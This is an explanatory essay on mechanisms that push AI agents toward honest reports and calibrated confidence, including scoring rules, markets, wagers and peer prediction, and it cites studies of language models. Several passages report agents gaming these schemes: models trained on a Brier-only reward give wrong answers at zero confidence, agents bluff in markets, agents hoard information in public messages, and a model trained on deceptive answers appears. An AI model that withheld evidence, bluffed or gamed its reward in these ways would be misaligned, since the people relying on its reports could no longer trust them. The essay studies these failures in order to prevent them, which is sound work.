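Majority voting removes the problem in this example. An agent's vote now changes the result only when the other two disagree, so each agent should vote according to its own log. Honest voting then gives the right answer 78.4% of the time. A designer can also collect what each log shows and let a program decide, so no agent has to guess when its vote will count.

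### Withholding evidence to avoid visible disagreement

In cheap talk models, B can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with models of verifiable disclosure, in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. Verifiable disclosure is closer to B's position when A can look up every log line B cites.

*Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) studies a sender who may or may not have seen some evidence. The sender has no stake in what the receiver does, but dislikes having the receiver think that the two of them disagree. Their starting opinions differ, and each knows the other's.

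For example, A expects a repair to take 40 minutes and B expects 50. A is surer of its estimate, so it would move a quarter of the way toward a new reading, while B would move halfway. A reading of 20 minutes would bring both to 35. A reading of 100 would leave A at 55 and B at 75, further apart than they started. In equilibrium, B shares readings within some distance of 20 and withholds the rest. When B shares nothing, A can't be sure B is hiding a reading, because B may not have one.

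Khalmetski and colleagues find that a sender who is less confident than the receiver tends to leave out evidence against the receiver's starting opinion, while a more confident sender tends to leave out evidence for it. The paper is about people, but a language model trained to win users' approval could face a similar incentive. It would then be most likely to leave out contrary evidence when a confident user was wrong.

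The receiver learns more from senders whose starting opinions are further from its own, if they are similarly confident. But senders prefer to talk to those who already agree with them, so an operator has a reason to decide which agents exchange evidence instead of letting them choose. However, if the sender cares about how much the two actually disagree, and not about how it looks, the receiver learns more from a sender with a similar opinion.

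### Scoring rules

An operator can give agents a reason to report honestly by scoring their reports once the cause of an outage is known. A *scoring rule* sets an agent's score based on its report and what turned out to be true. The rule is *strictly proper* if an agent gets its best expected score only by reporting its actual credence.

The best-known example is the *Brier score*. If B reports r, its penalty is (1 − r)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false. With a credence of 0.6, B can expect these penalties:

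- for saying 0.6: 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24
- for saying 0.9: 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33

The difference, 0.09, is the square of the exaggeration, 0.3. This is true for any credence and any report.

Penalizing agents by the plain distance between their report and the truth would be a mistake, because they would learn to report only 0 or 1. Zollman gives the example of someone who thinks a coin has a 0.51 chance of landing heads. Under this rule, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.4998, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.49.

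Even a proper rule fails if B gains enough from influencing A. If moving A is worth more than 0.09 to B, in the same units as the penalty, B will still say 0.9. Small lies add very little to the expected penalty, only 0.0025 for overstating by 0.05. If each extra 0.1 in B's report is worth 0.02 to its owner, B does best by overstating its credence by 0.1. Making the penalties ten times larger cuts the overstatement to 0.01. Capping B's influence on A also helps, because it makes a lie less valuable.

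The operator should score B's own sealed report. Rewarding B for how accurate A is after hearing the report would recreate the opening example, in which B says 0.9 to bring A to 0.6.

### Training models for honest confidence

Training is the most direct way to make a language model respond to a score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer and a confidence figure. The reward was one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. They compared the result with the same model rewarded only for correct answers.

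Accuracy on questions that require facts from several paragraphs was about the same with the Brier penalty (62.1%) as without it (63.0%). With the penalty, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on these questions and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the penalty on the multi-paragraph questions had a gap of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only to be correct. That is a large improvement, but a stated confidence of 0.7 from such a model could still be far off on an unfamiliar kind of outage.

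The reward needs the point for correctness because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models learn to do this. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on questions after the researchers removed two source paragraphs at random from each.

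| Reward during training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The expected reward explains the third row. If a calibrated model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward with the single penalty is p − p(1 − p), or p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns a higher expected reward. With the double penalty it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model then does better by giving up, and some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

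The double penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost nothing on another. Accuracy can also suffer under a sound reward. With one of the schemes that Tan and colleagues proved safe from this problem, accuracy on the easy questions in the second set was only 33%, compared with 53% for training on correctness alone.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes a way to remove the incentive to misreport confidence. The model first produces its answer, and the training then uses a logarithmic score to reward only the confidence it states in that answer. Zhu and colleagues used a similar score to train models' stated confidence for debate.

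### Markets and wagers

A *market scoring rule* lets agents take turns revising one public forecast. The operator pays each agent the previous forecast's penalty minus the penalty for the agent's own forecast, so an agent earns money by improving the forecast and loses money by making it worse. Copies of an agent earn nothing if they leave the forecast unchanged. If the forecast starts at 0.5 and the operator uses the Brier score, the operator's total payment is at most 0.25, however many agents take part.

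As *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) explains, agents that think only about their current payment will announce their true expectation. An agent that expects another turn may do better by bluffing.

Suppose again that a software change causes an outage only if two servers run different versions, and that each server independently has a 60% chance of running the old one. A knows one server's version and B knows the other's. The forecast starts at 0.48, and the agents report in the order A, B, A. If A sees the old version and honestly says 0.4, B can work out what A saw. B then knows whether the change will cause an outage and takes nearly all the profit.

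If A says 0.6 instead, B concludes that A saw the new version and moves the forecast to the wrong extreme. A then corrects it and earns a full point. A loses 0.03 points on its first turn by bluffing, but honesty would have earned it less than 0.01 in total. If A bluffs often, B will stop believing it, and A's honest reports will become useless too.

Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2010 that, in markets that use a logarithmic score, honest early trading is an equilibrium if the agents' evidence is independent given the truth, as with two separate logs that each point to the cause. They also proved that it is not an equilibrium if the evidence is independent outright, as with the two servers. An operator can prevent this kind of bluff by giving each agent only one turn.

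*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) ran 1,772 such markets among teams of three language-model agents. Each agent had part of the evidence, and together they always had enough to determine the answer. In the two easier settings, the median market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1. This fell to 0.73 in a harder setting and 0.5 in the hardest, where agents had to reason through several layers of what the others knew. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better in all but the hardest setting. There they failed about as often as older models, but more of their failures were forecasts near 0.5 and fewer were confident errors.

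The agents could also post public messages and keep private notes. In 99% of markets, the public messages were on average shorter than the notes and differed from them in content, which Galanis interprets as hoarding information. Length alone is weak evidence of this, because a short message can still reveal everything an agent knows. The agents also don't seem to have been following a long-term plan. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the market was certain to last nine rounds, and telling them to think ahead made no difference.

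Agents can also bet on their own reports. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, have each model submit a prediction and a wager, then use the wagers as weights in the combined forecast. A model's payout is

wager × (own score − a baseline from the others' reports − c × wager),

where c is a constant set by the designer. The model can't affect the baseline, so it maximizes its payout by predicting honestly, whatever the others do. Its best wager is its expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2c. If c is 0.5 and B expects to beat the baseline by 0.1, it should wager 0.1, and if it expects to do worse, it should wager nothing.

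An older mechanism guarantees honesty only if agents wouldn't change their beliefs after seeing one another's reports, which rules out any agent that conciliates. The new one drops that condition, and in tests on question answering and forecasting it predicted about as well as methods in which a central program learns the weights. But the guarantee covers only what B earns inside the mechanism, so an owner with enough at stake in the final forecast could still gain by having B report falsely.

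### When nobody learns the answer

Engineers never find the cause of some outages, so they have no answer to score agents' reports against. *Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores each report by how well it predicts another agent's report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarizes their result that, with a common prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium even if no one ever learns the truth.

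Suppose A and B each give a verdict that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors and an even prior. If B concludes that the software change was the cause, A has a 68% chance of concluding the same. The operator turns B's verdict into a forecast of 0.68 that A will blame the change, and scores that forecast with the Brier score. If A is honest, B's expected penalty is 0.22 for an honest verdict and 0.35 for the opposite one.

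But if both agents blame the change every time without opening a log, each has a penalty of only 0.10. Honest reporting is one of several equilibria, and in this example an uninformative one gives each agent a lower penalty.

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, asks each agent for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 40% of agents blame the change when the typical prediction was 25%, those agents each gain ln(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47. An agent's sincere opinion is some evidence that others share it, so the agent should expect that opinion to be more common than the group predicts. The original proof assumes a large group with a common prior.

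Both methods are less reliable when the agents are copies of one model. If two copies misread a timestamp in the same way, the misreading predicts the other copy's report better than the correct reading does, so peer prediction would penalize a copy that corrected the mistake. The truth serum rewards answers that are more common than the agents predicted, so honesty earns no bonus if copies can predict exactly how their model's answers are distributed.

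*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that agents' signals are independent given the truth, on the grounds that each agent runs separately. But copies that run separately can still share errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured such errors in markets of Llama 3.1 8B copies. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. Across different models, the correlation was 0.40. These figures come from 50 questions per trial, chosen from a test of common misconceptions, so the correlation may be lower on server logs.

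Peer prediction can still expose a lone liar among copies. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate model predict the other agents' answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. Training it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones then recovered most of the loss.

The model that made the predictions had only 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as Llama, but training on its predictions worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The answers came from four copies of Llama, and only one was instructed to deceive, so the honest copies could agree with one another. Qiu and colleagues' theorems don't cover agents that collude, and a mistake that all four copies shared could have earned a high score.

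### When an agent doesn't know its own credence

All these methods assume that B has a credence to report, but a language model may report 0.8 in one session and 0.4 in the next, given the same logs. If its reports scatter around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its expected Brier penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.28. B can't avoid the extra 0.04 by being more honest, because the scatter doesn't come from dishonesty.

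Asking in 20 fresh sessions and averaging the answers would cut the extra penalty to 0.002. Training also helps. Damani and colleagues found that their model's confidence varied less between lines of reasoning that led to the same answer, and it less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

Averaging won't help if B gives the same answers every time but those answers contradict each other. Suppose B always gives 0.8 when A asks whether software caused the outage and 0.5 when A asks whether hardware did, even though only one of them can be the cause. A higher penalty for lying won't help B work out which figure to change. A's only option is to recalibrate both figures using B's track record.
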